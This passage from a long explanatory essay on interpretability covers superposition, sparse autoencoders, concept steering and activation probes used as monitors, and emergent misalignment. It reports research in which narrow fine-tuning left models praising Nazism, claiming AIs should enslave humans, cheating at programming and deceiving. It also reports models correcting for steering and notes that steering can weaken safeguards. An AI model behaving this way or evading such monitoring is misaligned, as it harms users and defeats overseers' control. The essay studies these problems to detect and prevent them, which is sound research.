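and the cut removes the negative values. The network recovers feature 1 perfectly and reports nothing else. Now let features 1 and 3 be present together. Their directions are 144 degrees apart and largely cancel, so both outputs come to −0.17 and the cut turns them into zero. Feature 2 lies between them and receives a contribution from each, so its output is 0.447. The network misses both features that are present and partly reports one that is absent.

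Such errors are tolerable if they are rare. When each feature is absent 90 percent of the time, two or more occur together in only about 8 percent of inputs. When each is absent 80 percent of the time, this rises to 26 percent. A linear network lacks the cut at zero, so interference does harm even when only one feature is present, and the network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

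High-dimensional spaces have much more room, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Many features of text, such as a reference to one little-known person, are also extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues therefore expect superposition in real language models, although they suspect that the neat shapes partly reflect their toy set-up. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), a follow-up to the toy model, found that more frequent features tend to be better represented and that changing the weight decay changes the degree of superposition. Adjusting weight decay therefore gives engineers some influence over how crowded the representation is, but not over which concepts are in it.

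Superposition can also cause false alarms. In our example, someone who monitored the two activations to detect feature 2 would get a false alarm whenever features 1 and 3 occurred together.

### Separating the features with sparse autoencoders

To undo superposition, researchers train a second network on the activations of the first. A *sparse autoencoder* takes a vector x of activations, computes a much longer list of numbers f = max(0, Ex), and tries to reconstruct x as Df. Training minimises

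(size of x − Df)² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f),

usually with a smoother substitute for the second term. The penalty λ makes the autoencoder explain each activation vector with as few entries as possible. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and researchers look at the texts on which its entry is active to work out what it represents. For the pentagon, the ideal result would be five columns, one for each feature.

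For a language model, nobody knows how many columns to ask for or which answer would be correct. Paulo and Belrose, cited in *Learning to Read Out* (2026), found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If the columns were simply the model's own features, we would expect separate training runs to find the same ones.

Another difficulty is that the method treats concepts as independent directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a concept forms a curve or a surface instead. An autoencoder can use a small group of columns that together span the whole shape, or it can use many columns that each respond to one small region of it. In the second case, one concept appears in the list as many features, and a person who inspects them one by one may not notice that they belong together.

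### Circles and spokes

Engels and colleagues used this difficulty to search for concepts that need more than one dimension. They grouped autoencoder columns that pointed in similar directions, then examined the shape of the activations that each group reconstructed on its own. They found circles for days, months and years in GPT-2, an early language model, and for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger one.

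A single direction can't describe such a circle, because Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along the direction that points to Monday. The circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, so the representation is still linear in a weaker sense. It contradicts the claim that every concept lies along a line, but not the claim that activations are a sum of a few separate parts.

Engels and colleagues also altered the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models use them to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. When asked for the month six months after August, that model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using general machinery for base-10 addition, and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating around a twelve-month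 circle. Changing the circle could affect the answer on either account, because a model that adds still needs the starting month and might read it from the circle. We would expect the circle to exist even if the model never rotated around it, since the statistics of the text are enough to produce it.

The circle of weekdays may not be continuous. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested whether the points between neighbouring days represent anything in three language models. When they moved the activations round the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the models' behaviour hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days.

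They then looked for something that might occupy the gaps between days. In Llama-3.1-8B, mentioning an early or late hour shifted a day's position towards its neighbour, as Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activations up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the plane of the circle moved it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The second claim of the linear hypothesis therefore held weakly in the circle, since an observer could detect a trace of the time of day there, but the third failed, since changing that trace had almost no effect on the prediction.

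With uncertain sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the two days, so they did not fill the spaces between days either. They moved inwards as the sentence became less certain. In ordinary web text, the preceding words moved all seven days together without rotating them into those spaces.

Gupta and colleagues therefore describe seven spokes instead of a ring. This partly restores the simpler picture, because each day has its own direction and the distance along it reflects how definite the day is. But the seven directions share a plane, so they are far from independent. Weekdays are also discrete, and a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently. Part of the step-like pattern comes from the model preparing to output the names of days, but a weaker pattern remained when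 the researchers excluded those words.

### Do different models learn the same concepts?

If all large models used the same representations, researchers could study a concept in one model and apply what they learned to others. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when one is trained on images and another on text. They suggested that this happens because the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

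Researchers compare two models by giving them matching inputs, such as photographs and their captions, and calculating a similarity score from the activations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that several common scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated.

One cause is width. For n inputs and d dimensions, scores that compare overall geometry have a chance level of about d/n, because high-dimensional data contain many accidental correlations. Doubling the width therefore roughly doubles the score for unrelated models. The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the best accidental match is likely to be higher for the deeper pair.

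To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairs many times, so that photographs no longer go with their captions, and recalculate the score each time. If the original score came from the best-matching pair of layers, they also use the best-matching pair after each shuffle. They count a score as similarity only if it is higher than almost all the shuffled scores. After this correction, the reported convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared.

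Models for images and text still matched well above chance in which inputs they place near each other, but not in how near. The measure of shared neighbours takes the k inputs closest to a given one in each model and counts how many appear in both sets. By chance, the share in common would be k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs, regardless of the size of the models. With 1,000 inputs and ten neighbours, that is about 1 percent.

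*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises a philosophical objection. Even if the similarity between models is real, we can't conclude that they represent a single underlying reality until we can explain what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. The paper suggests looking for that explanation in how a model uses its representations to perform tasks.

If one model places two sentences about fraud close together, another probably will too. This agreement is useful for control, but we can't tell from it which direction in the second model represents fraud, or whether any direction does. A detector built for the first model would therefore need new calibration and testing for the second.

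### What counts as a feature

All of this work is about features, but researchers don't agree on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". It could be a property that people understand, but that would exclude a chemical pattern that nobody yet understands, which a network that predicts protein structures might learn. Or it could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a single unit. They preferred the third definition, though they admitted it was slightly circular. Applying it also requires having the larger network.

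Engels and colleagues give a more formal answer. They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some of the possible inputs. A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that vary independently, or into two that never occur together. Under this definition, latitude and longitude could be two features, while a circle of weekdays is one. Real data rarely pass or fail this test exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how reducible a feature is. The number of features could also change with the texts used, even if the model stays the same, because two properties may vary independently in one collection and together in another.

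The missing definition matters most for showing that a model is safe. To show that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, Elhage and colleagues suggest listing all its features and checking what the model can do with them. They regard this as a promising way to find dangers that nobody thought to look for. But the list must be complete, and the pentagon shows that the number of dimensions doesn't limit its length. The length of a sparse autoencoder's list doesn't reveal how many features the model has either, because the researcher chooses it. Someone who searches ten million columns and finds no sign of deception can't tell whether the concept is absent from the model, split across several columns that look harmless, or present in the model but missing from the autoencoder.

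Training models without superposition might avoid the problem, because each unit would carry one feature and a list of the units would be a list of the features. In the toy network, a penalty on the activations removes superposition but raises the loss. Elhage and colleagues expect the loss to rise a lot in language models, because superposition lets a model of a given size store much more. Even without superposition, an inspector would have to recognise concepts that need several units at once, such as the days of the week.

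## From a formula for features to steering and monitoring

It may be impossible to list all of a language model's features, but someone who wants to control one behaviour may need only one concept. A group around Mikhail Belkin and Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan turned a formula for how networks select features into a learning algorithm, then used the algorithm to find chosen concepts inside language models. This is the most direct route so far from a theory of feature learning to a tool for control, although simpler tools do much of what this one does.

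### Which inputs move the output

Suppose a function receives 100 numbers but depends on only two of them:

f(x) = x₁x₂.

We can find which inputs matter by nudging each one slightly and measuring how much the output changes. The gradient lists these sensitivities. Here it is (x₂, x₁, 0, …, 0), because a small change in x₁ changes the product by x₂ times that amount, and the last 98 inputs have no effect. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.5, its first two entries are 0.5 and 2.

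The *gradient outer product* is a table of the products of every pair of gradient entries, including each entry with itself. For the function x₁x₂, the top row starts with x₂² and x₁x₂, the second row starts with x₁x₂ and x₁², and all other entries are zero. If the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, x₁² and x₂² are 1 on average and x₁x₂ is 0. The *average gradient outer product* therefore has a 1 in the first two places on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which identifies the two coordinates that matter. Correlations between single inputs and the output would not identify them, since the average of x₁ × x₁x₂ is zero, and so is the corresponding average for every other input.

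Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose that training builds this table into a network's weights. *Science* published the work in 2024. Their *neural feature ansatz* (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution) states that for a layer with weight matrix W,

WᵀW ∝ average of (∇f)(∇f)ᵀ,

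where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's inputs. The left side measures how strongly the layer responds to each direction in its input. The right side measures how much that direction affects the final output.

A small network can compute x₁x₂ exactly as

¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²,

with one unit for each square. For this network, WᵀW has a 2 wherever the average gradient outer product has a 1, so the ansatz holds. Now double the weights into the first unit and divide its output weight by four. The network still computes x₁x₂, but the relevant corner of WᵀW now has 5s on the diagonal and 3s off it, so the ansatz fails. The formula is therefore a claim about which weights training tends to find, and experiments can prove it wrong.

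### How far the formula holds

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two networks to tell whether people in photographs wore glasses. In one, they froze the first layer at its random starting values. Both networks fitted the training data equally well, but the one with the trainable first layer made far fewer errors on new photographs, and its WᵀW matrix highlighted the pixels where glasses appear. On four other face tasks, including detecting smiles and neckties, the first-layer correlation between the two sides of the formula ranged from 0.970 to 0.998.

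The broadest test covered 121 classification tasks on tabular data. In networks with five hidden layers, the median correlation was above 0.85. That is strong agreement, but it leaves room for substantial differences. The researchers had also made the agreement easier to detect by initializing the first layer near zero and subtracting the initial weights.

They prove the ansatz only for gradient descent that trains one layer at a time, either in ensembles of networks or with the trained layer starting at zero. For ordinary training, which changes all layers together, the evidence is experimental.

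The exact form of the formula is also uncertain. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses the square root of the average gradient outer product instead of the matrix itself, and notes that the match is typically high but imperfect, depending on the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure. Deep linear networks show why a square root can be right. If the two channel weights for a mode in the living-things network start out equal, both are √s once the network has learned the mode with strength s. The mode then contributes s to WᵀW in the first layer, but s² to the average gradient outer product. The four modes contribute 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1 to WᵀW, and 7, 3, 1 and 1 to the average gradient outer product, so only the square root matches exactly. The cosine similarity without the square root is still 0.96, where 1 would mean perfect proportionality, so a high score does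 not show that the formula has the right exponent.

The ansatz also does not predict features before training, because the gradients come from the trained network. It is more useful for finding what a network relies on. One network recognised lipstick in celebrity photographs with 90.79 percent accuracy, yet its average gradient outer product gave most weight to pixels around the eyes. When the researchers replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.66 percent. Replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 percent, to slightly above chance. The ansatz also suggests how this reliance could form, since training would give more weight to whatever already influences the output most.

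### Learning features without a neural network

Anyone can calculate an average gradient outer product for any smooth predictor, including a kernel method. A *recursive feature machine*, or RFM, uses this to adapt the kernel method's normally fixed measure of similarity to the task. One common version measures the similarity of inputs x and z by

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L),

where L sets how fast similarity falls with distance and M says how much each direction counts. At the start, M counts all directions equally. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

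1. Fit the kernel method to the labelled examples.
2. Calculate the average gradient outer product of the fitted predictor, and use it as the new M.

For the function x₁x₂ with 100 input coordinates, the squared distance between two random inputs is 200 on average, and the two coordinates that matter contribute only 4 of that, or 2 percent. The kernel therefore compares inputs mostly by irrelevant coordinates. If the first fit is poor but still ten times as sensitive, by the measure in M, to each of the first two coordinates as to any of the others, the new M raises those two coordinates' share of the squared distance to about 17 percent. The next fit is less affected by noise from the irrelevant coordinates, so its gradients should point more clearly at x₁ and x₂. If the process reaches the ideal M, the other 98 coordinates no longer count at all.

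No step uses backpropagation, the procedure that passes errors back through the layers of a neural network to adjust its weights. RFMs were originally a tool for extracting relevant features from tabular data, according to the abstract of a Fields Institute talk, *Feature learning, alignment and the linear representation hypothesis*. Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks with more than 150 such data sets. *Emergence in non-neural models* shows that RFMs also grok modular arithmetic, so grokking does not require a neural network.

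This is better support for the theory than the correlations alone. If the average gradient outer product only described what networks had already learned, building it into a different kind of learner probably would not help so much.

### Finding a concept in a language model

An RFM can also take a language model's activations as input and learn which directions in them distinguish texts that involve a concept from texts that don't. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) applied the method to three models that anyone can download, two from Meta's Llama family and one from Google's Gemma family, ranging from 8 to 70 billion parameters. *Science* published an expanded version, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, in February 2026.

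To find the concept "fear of marriage", a researcher starts with general statements such as "Life is what you make it" and asks the model for its thoughts on each. For half of the prompts, the researcher first tells the model to speak as someone who is afraid of marriage. The rest of the procedure is the same for every concept:

1. Run the prompts and record the activations in each layer at one token near the end.
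2. Train a separate RFM on each layer to predict which prompts contained the instruction.
3. Take the direction to which each RFM's prediction is most sensitive. This is the layer's *concept vector*, and mathematically it is the top eigenvector of M.

To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of each layer's concept vector to the activations at every token while the model writes its answer. A negative multiple suppresses the concept. The researcher has to tune the multiple for each concept and model. A monitor measures how far the activations extend along the same vectors in every layer, without changing the activations, and a final predictor combines these measurements into a single prediction.

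The *Science* version tested 512 concepts in five classes: fears (of marriage, insects or buttons), kinds of expert, moods, fondness for particular places, and personas such as Ada Lovelace (MIT News, *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*). MIT News gives an example with 100 prompts that involve the concept and 100 that do not. *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (Patringenaru, 2026), an announcement from the University of California San Diego, reports that finding a concept and steering towards it took less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor and used fewer than 500 training samples. The models included some of the largest open ones from the Llama and DeepSeek families. The researchers observed that newer and larger models were easier to steer, but they could not test commercial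 closed models such as Claude.

### What steering achieved

Steering could change an answer's language, for example from English to Mandarin, and its style, from modern prose to Shakespearean English. Adding several vectors together could also combine concepts. In another experiment, Beaglehole and colleagues trained an RFM on Amazon reviews with ratings from one to five. By varying how strongly they steered a model, they could make its reviews of 100 ordinary items range from very negative through moderate to very positive.

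The most demanding comparison was translating programs from Python to JavaScript. The researchers compared RFMs with four simpler ways of finding a concept vector:

- *Difference of means* subtracts the average activations without the concept from the average with it.
- Principal component analysis takes the main direction in which the activations vary.
- Linear and logistic regression each find the weighted sum of activations that best predicts the label.

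GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, graded the programs from 1 to 5. RFMs scored best overall, the two kinds of regression also beat difference of means, and principal component analysis produced no valid translations. To check the grades, the researchers ran 15 randomly chosen programs that had scored 5. Fourteen passed at least five test cases, and the last did so after they removed a stray bracket. But all five methods worked about equally well for translation between human languages.

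A steered answer can express the intended concept and still be false. When asked about the American football player Cam Newton and steered towards Isaac Newton, Llama described Cam Newton as an English mathematician born in 1646. The researchers count this as a success because they wanted the model to interpret the name differently whatever the prompt said. When they steered towards Cam Newton instead, vectors from linear regression led the model to claim that Newton had invented baseball, while the RFM vector led it to describe the football player. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the methods differ in this way.

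The same technique can weaken a model's safeguards.

### Monitors compared with judges

A developer who wants to catch false or harmful text can ask a language model to judge it or train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The table shows the accuracy of both methods on three datasets related to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Each probe combines information from every layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

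| Method | HaluEval | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM probe | 93.8% | 68.4% | 64.5% |
| Linear regression probe | 92.9% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
| Logistic regression probe | 93.5% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 60.0% | 54.3% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 65.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

On HaluEval, predictions from a fairly small model's activations are correct far more often than the model's own answers. On FAVA, Llama as a judge correctly flagged no hallucinations, so its 54.3 percent score comes entirely from texts without them. Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that models contain more knowledge than their answers express.

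The comparison with GPT-4o is uneven because the probes learned from labelled examples of each task, about 12,000 for HaluEval, while the judges received only a prompt. A probe may therefore do well partly because it has learned how HaluEval's false answers are worded. When the researchers applied directions learned from question answering to HaluEval's general texts, the advantage shrank from about 34 points to 8, with the best probe reaching 84.6 percent and Llama as a judge reaching 76.8 percent.

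The test on toxic messages is fairer because it included a text classifier that other researchers had trained for that collection. The classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.772, where F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases caught, and 1 is perfect. The best probe reached 0.754, and GPT-4o without training for this task reached 0.544. For toxicity, then, most of the gain over GPT-4o seems to come from labelled examples, and reading activations did not improve the score further. Probes may still take less computation, since a model has to compute its activations anyway.

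*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), an independent comparison, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that asking a model directly is a reasonable baseline when computing time is plentiful, but that probes can do substantially better given enough training data. It recommends combining the two by asking the model the monitoring question and then applying a probe to its activations. It also finds that when computing time is short, probes work better on the output of a sparse autoencoder than on raw activations.

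### How much credit the theory deserves

For monitoring, the theory adds little to much older methods. On HaluEval, the RFM probe beat logistic regression by 0.3 points, and on the other two datasets the differences were mostly within the margins of error. The clearest gain appeared when each probe could use only one layer and had to transfer from question answering to general texts. The RFM scored 82.0 percent, linear regression 78.6 and logistic regression 71.0. Combining all layers closed most of this gap, with linear regression reaching 84.0 percent.

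This may be because RFMs and linear regression look for the same direction when a concept depends on one weighted sum of the activations, w·x. The average gradient outer product is then a multiple of wwᵀ, so its top eigenvector is w. An RFM may still find w more accurately from a few hundred noisy examples, but if the linear representation hypothesis is right about a concept, there is no structure that only the RFM can detect.

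Suppose a concept is present when x₁x₂ is positive. Inputs with the concept have the same average as those without it, so difference of means finds nothing, while an RFM can find the plane that x₁ and x₂ span. But this plane contains no good direction for steering. Adding a little to x₁ raises the product if x₂ is positive and lowers it if x₂ is negative, and small changes in every other direction are just as unreliable. So the theory's clearest advantage is in detecting concepts like this one, where its way of steering is least likely to work.

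Even for simple concepts, the best direction for detecting can differ from the best direction for steering. Suppose two activations vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and both rise by 1 on average when a text is in French. The best linear detector divides each shift by that activation's variance, which gives the direction (1, 0.11), so it relies mostly on the less noisy activation. To move an English text to where French texts typically lie, we would add the difference of means, (1, 1). The two directions are 39 degrees apart.

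By this reasoning, difference of means should steer better than regression, yet it did worse on program translation. Beaglehole and colleagues note that English and Chinese are trivial to tell apart because the characters differ, and they see no reason in advance why a direction that separates the two should also make a model translate. They call the link between detection and steering a fundamental open question. The neural feature ansatz does not answer it, because it relates a network's weights to that network's own output. Here the output that matters is the language model's, but the gradients come from a separate predictor fitted to the language model's activations.

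In a follow-up paper, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) call existing steering methods "remarkably brittle" and show that results depend heavily on choices the theory does not cover. They used the same 512 concepts, Llama-3.1-8B, prompts and RFM as before, and varied only which token's activations the RFM learned from. Every prompt ended with the same formatting tokens, including two markers that open and close a header naming the next speaker. The table shows the share of concepts they could steer successfully.

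| Class of concept | Opening marker | Closing marker | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Fondness for a place | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

The original study had used the closing marker. The last column uses *attention*, the model's measure of how much one token draws on another. In each layer, the researchers picked the formatting token that drew most on the instruction introducing the concept. They used the strength of that attention as the label, instead of a yes or no, because the same instruction affects some prompts much more than others. A fear of snakes, for instance, matters more to a question about one's greatest fear than to one about the colour of the sky. With this change the success rate rose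 above 90 percent, and the full method reached about 95 percent.

RFMs gave the best results overall, but choosing the token by attention brought similar gains for difference of means, principal component analysis and both kinds of regression. The choice of token can therefore matter at least as much as the theory-based part of the method. Radhakrishnan worked on both studies, so independent researchers still need to check the 95 percent figure.

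The closing-marker column also shows how a failed search can mislead. A researcher who tried only that token might have concluded that Llama had no usable direction for most fears, when a different token would have revealed one.

### Where steering fails

A user could simply ask for most of the 512 concepts, and the extraction procedure itself depends on an instruction that already makes the model adopt the concept. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that steering can activate concepts in ways that prompting can't. Steering would be most valuable in those cases, but for ordinary requests a written instruction is hard to beat. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an independent project, used a sparse autoencoder to make a Llama model preoccupied with the Eiffel Tower. Its refined method still did worse than a direct instruction in the system prompt, the text given to a model before a conversation starts to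 guide its behavior. Steering several Eiffel Tower features at once was only slightly better than steering one well-chosen feature. The project tested autoencoders rather than RFMs, but its results show why a count of successfully steered concepts needs a comparison with prompting.

A steering method can also have a high success rate and still change behaviours it wasn't meant to change. *SteeringControl* (2025) tests five popular steering methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and checks whether steering one safety-relevant behaviour alters others. Success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, and poor combinations had severe side effects. A developer therefore can't assume that a vector is safe because the same method worked for another concept or a similar vector worked in another model.

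Keeping the steered text away from users can avoid most of these side effects. *Steering vectors can help LLM judges* describes using steering to produce a second answer, which a judge model compares with the original. In one example, a user asked how to improve at writing essays, and the original answer subtly encouraged reliance on AI. The judge gave that answer 3 for manipulation when it saw it alone, and 7 when it could compare it with the steered answer. The steered answer only has to be different enough to expose the problem, so its quality matters less.

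Some models also recover from steering while they are still writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics, such as body positions during a mathematics question, and found that it could detect that it had gone off topic and correct itself. They tested only harmless topics, so it is unknown whether the same mechanism would counteract steering that a developer uses for safety. They could examine only one layer with a sparse autoencoder, so they could not trace the whole mechanism.

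The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that developers should prepare for such resistance to grow. It suggests that resistance to steering could develop as fast as models' ability to recognise when they are being tested, which went from a curiosity to a major concern in about a year and a half. This is an analogy with little direct evidence so far, and it seems to conflict with Beaglehole and colleagues' observation that newer and larger models are easier to steer. Both could be true, since a model might readily adopt a requested mood or persona but still correct for steering that spoils its answer to a mathematics question. Testing this would require steering a series of increasingly capable models towards both kinds of concept and measuring how often each model recovers.

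## Emergent misalignment: when narrow training changes general behaviour

Steering affects a model only while someone is adjusting its activations, whereas fine-tuning changes its parameters. Companies routinely use fine-tuning to adapt a model to one kind of task. In 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. They called this *emergent misalignment*. A model is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users want. Researchers have since proposed several explanations.

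### The insecure-code experiment

The main account is a 2026 *Nature* article by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, which builds on a February 2025 preprint. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each answer was only code with a security flaw, without comment or warning. On new programming tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as expected. But its answers to harmless questions about other subjects also included illegal advice, praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AIs should enslave humans.

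To measure the change, the researchers asked eight open questions many times and had another copy of GPT-4o grade the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1. These figures depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the original team selected the eight questions, and that the rate was only 6 percent on a set of 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

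The control conditions help narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so practice at coding is not enough. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not show the same broad change. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal, as well as on the code itself.

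The article says the findings surprised even researchers in the field. It gives no figures for what researchers had expected, so we can't tell how many would have predicted the result.

Later experiments in the article show that the effect requires neither code nor safety training. Training on number sequences full of figures such as 666 and 911 also produced it, and a model that had only been pre-trained showed it too. Versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in misalignment after about 40 steps, while coding performance was still improving. The misalignment therefore did not develop in a separate, later stage that developers could avoid by stopping early.

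### A persona among two million features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. The team, at OpenAI, found that bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance had the same broad effect as insecure code. They then took a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the model's activations for ordinary pre-training text, and did the following:

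1. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after harmful fine-tuning.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered the original model towards each of these and looked for features that caused misalignment. For the strongest ones, they also checked that steering fine-tuned models away from the feature reduced it.

Ten features stood out. The most powerful is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, because that lowers the training loss. The model then takes on the rest of those characters' behaviour too. Reinforcement learning experiments gave this explanation some support. Rewarding bad answers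 also caused broad misalignment, even though the model received only a score for each answer, which carries far less information than a written example. This suggests that the training strengthened something the model had already learned.

To test whether the feature could serve as a warning, the researchers also mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the examples were bad, although behavioural tests still found no misalignment. Those tests detected it at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. The feature also became more active in a model trained to cheat at programming, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive. This is useful detection, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers knew which misbehaviour to look for, could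 easily elicit it, and could compare the model with a copy from just before a short period of training.

A warning before training would be even better. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2025 that measures how far the texts in a dataset extend along a direction for a trait such as evil.

Nadaf tested the causal claim by finding the persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning. The study ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The directions were the resulting differences in activations, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect.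 Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which may be why the broad change didn't appear. The study also tested only one model.

Some researchers question the persona account. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models prompted to be evil. The fine-tuned models behaved worst on questions similar to their training data, while the prompted models showed no such consistent pattern. This is good evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but it does not rule out a persona feature that some questions activate more than others. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that, besides shifting a model towards one character, fine-tuning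 may damage its ability to keep different characters apart.

### Do separately trained models change in the same way?

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from each of several fine-tuned models. The directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 out of a possible 1. If this held generally, researchers could use a single direction to detect or reduce misalignment, whatever data had caused it.

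*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models, each trained on bad advice in a different subject: medicine, finance or sport. They gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35 percent of questions outside their training subjects. The study also compared pairs of fixed answers written by the medical model, one aligned and one misaligned. In nine of ten validation pairs, the financial and sports models had also shifted towards the misaligned answer.

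But all three datasets consist of people asking for advice. Li and colleagues extended the comparison to insecure code and found much less agreement. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the average similarity between directions was 0.77 for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction lowered misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.3 percent. The idea of a shared direction was therefore testable, but it failed outside the family of datasets that had suggested it, and a developer who relied on it could make a model worse.

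### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

The persona account doesn't explain why training fails to find a narrower solution, such as "give bad advice about medicine only". In 2026, Soligo and colleagues argued that the general solution is easier to reach. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that their argument rests on measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, an efficient solution fits the data with a small change to the parameters, and a stable one still fits after a small disturbance.

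A linear example shows how this could work. Suppose a model's tendency to give a harmful answer is

harm = a × p + b × m,

where p is a general "bad adviser" feature with strength 1 on every question, and m is a medical feature with strength 0.5 on medical questions and 0 on all others. The weights a and b start at zero, and the training examples require a harm score of 1 on medical questions. A purely narrow solution exists, with a = 0 and b = 2. But the gradient for a is always twice the gradient for b, so training ends at a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. The harm score on every other subject is then 0.8. This solution also needs a much smaller change, since its squared weights add up to 0.8 instead of 4.

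The outcome depends on the feature strengths and the training data. If the medical feature had strength 2, *a* would end at 0.2 and much less harm would spread. If the data also included good answers on other subjects, only the narrow solution would fit. To predict a real model's behaviour with this argument, we would need to know the strengths of its relevant features before training.

Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model with an equal or lower training loss. We would expect this if the broad solution is easier, but varying the schedule is only one way to search. Nadaf tested a different version of the idea, that the persona directions are unusually flat, so the model can move along them with little increase in loss. Instead,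 the loss rose with the square of the distance, as at an ordinary minimum, and its total curvature was about seven times that along random directions. If the broad solution is easier, this kind of flatness does not explain why.

The argument provides no detector. It does suggest a remedy, which is to make the narrow solution cheaper or the broad one more costly.

### What researchers can forecast

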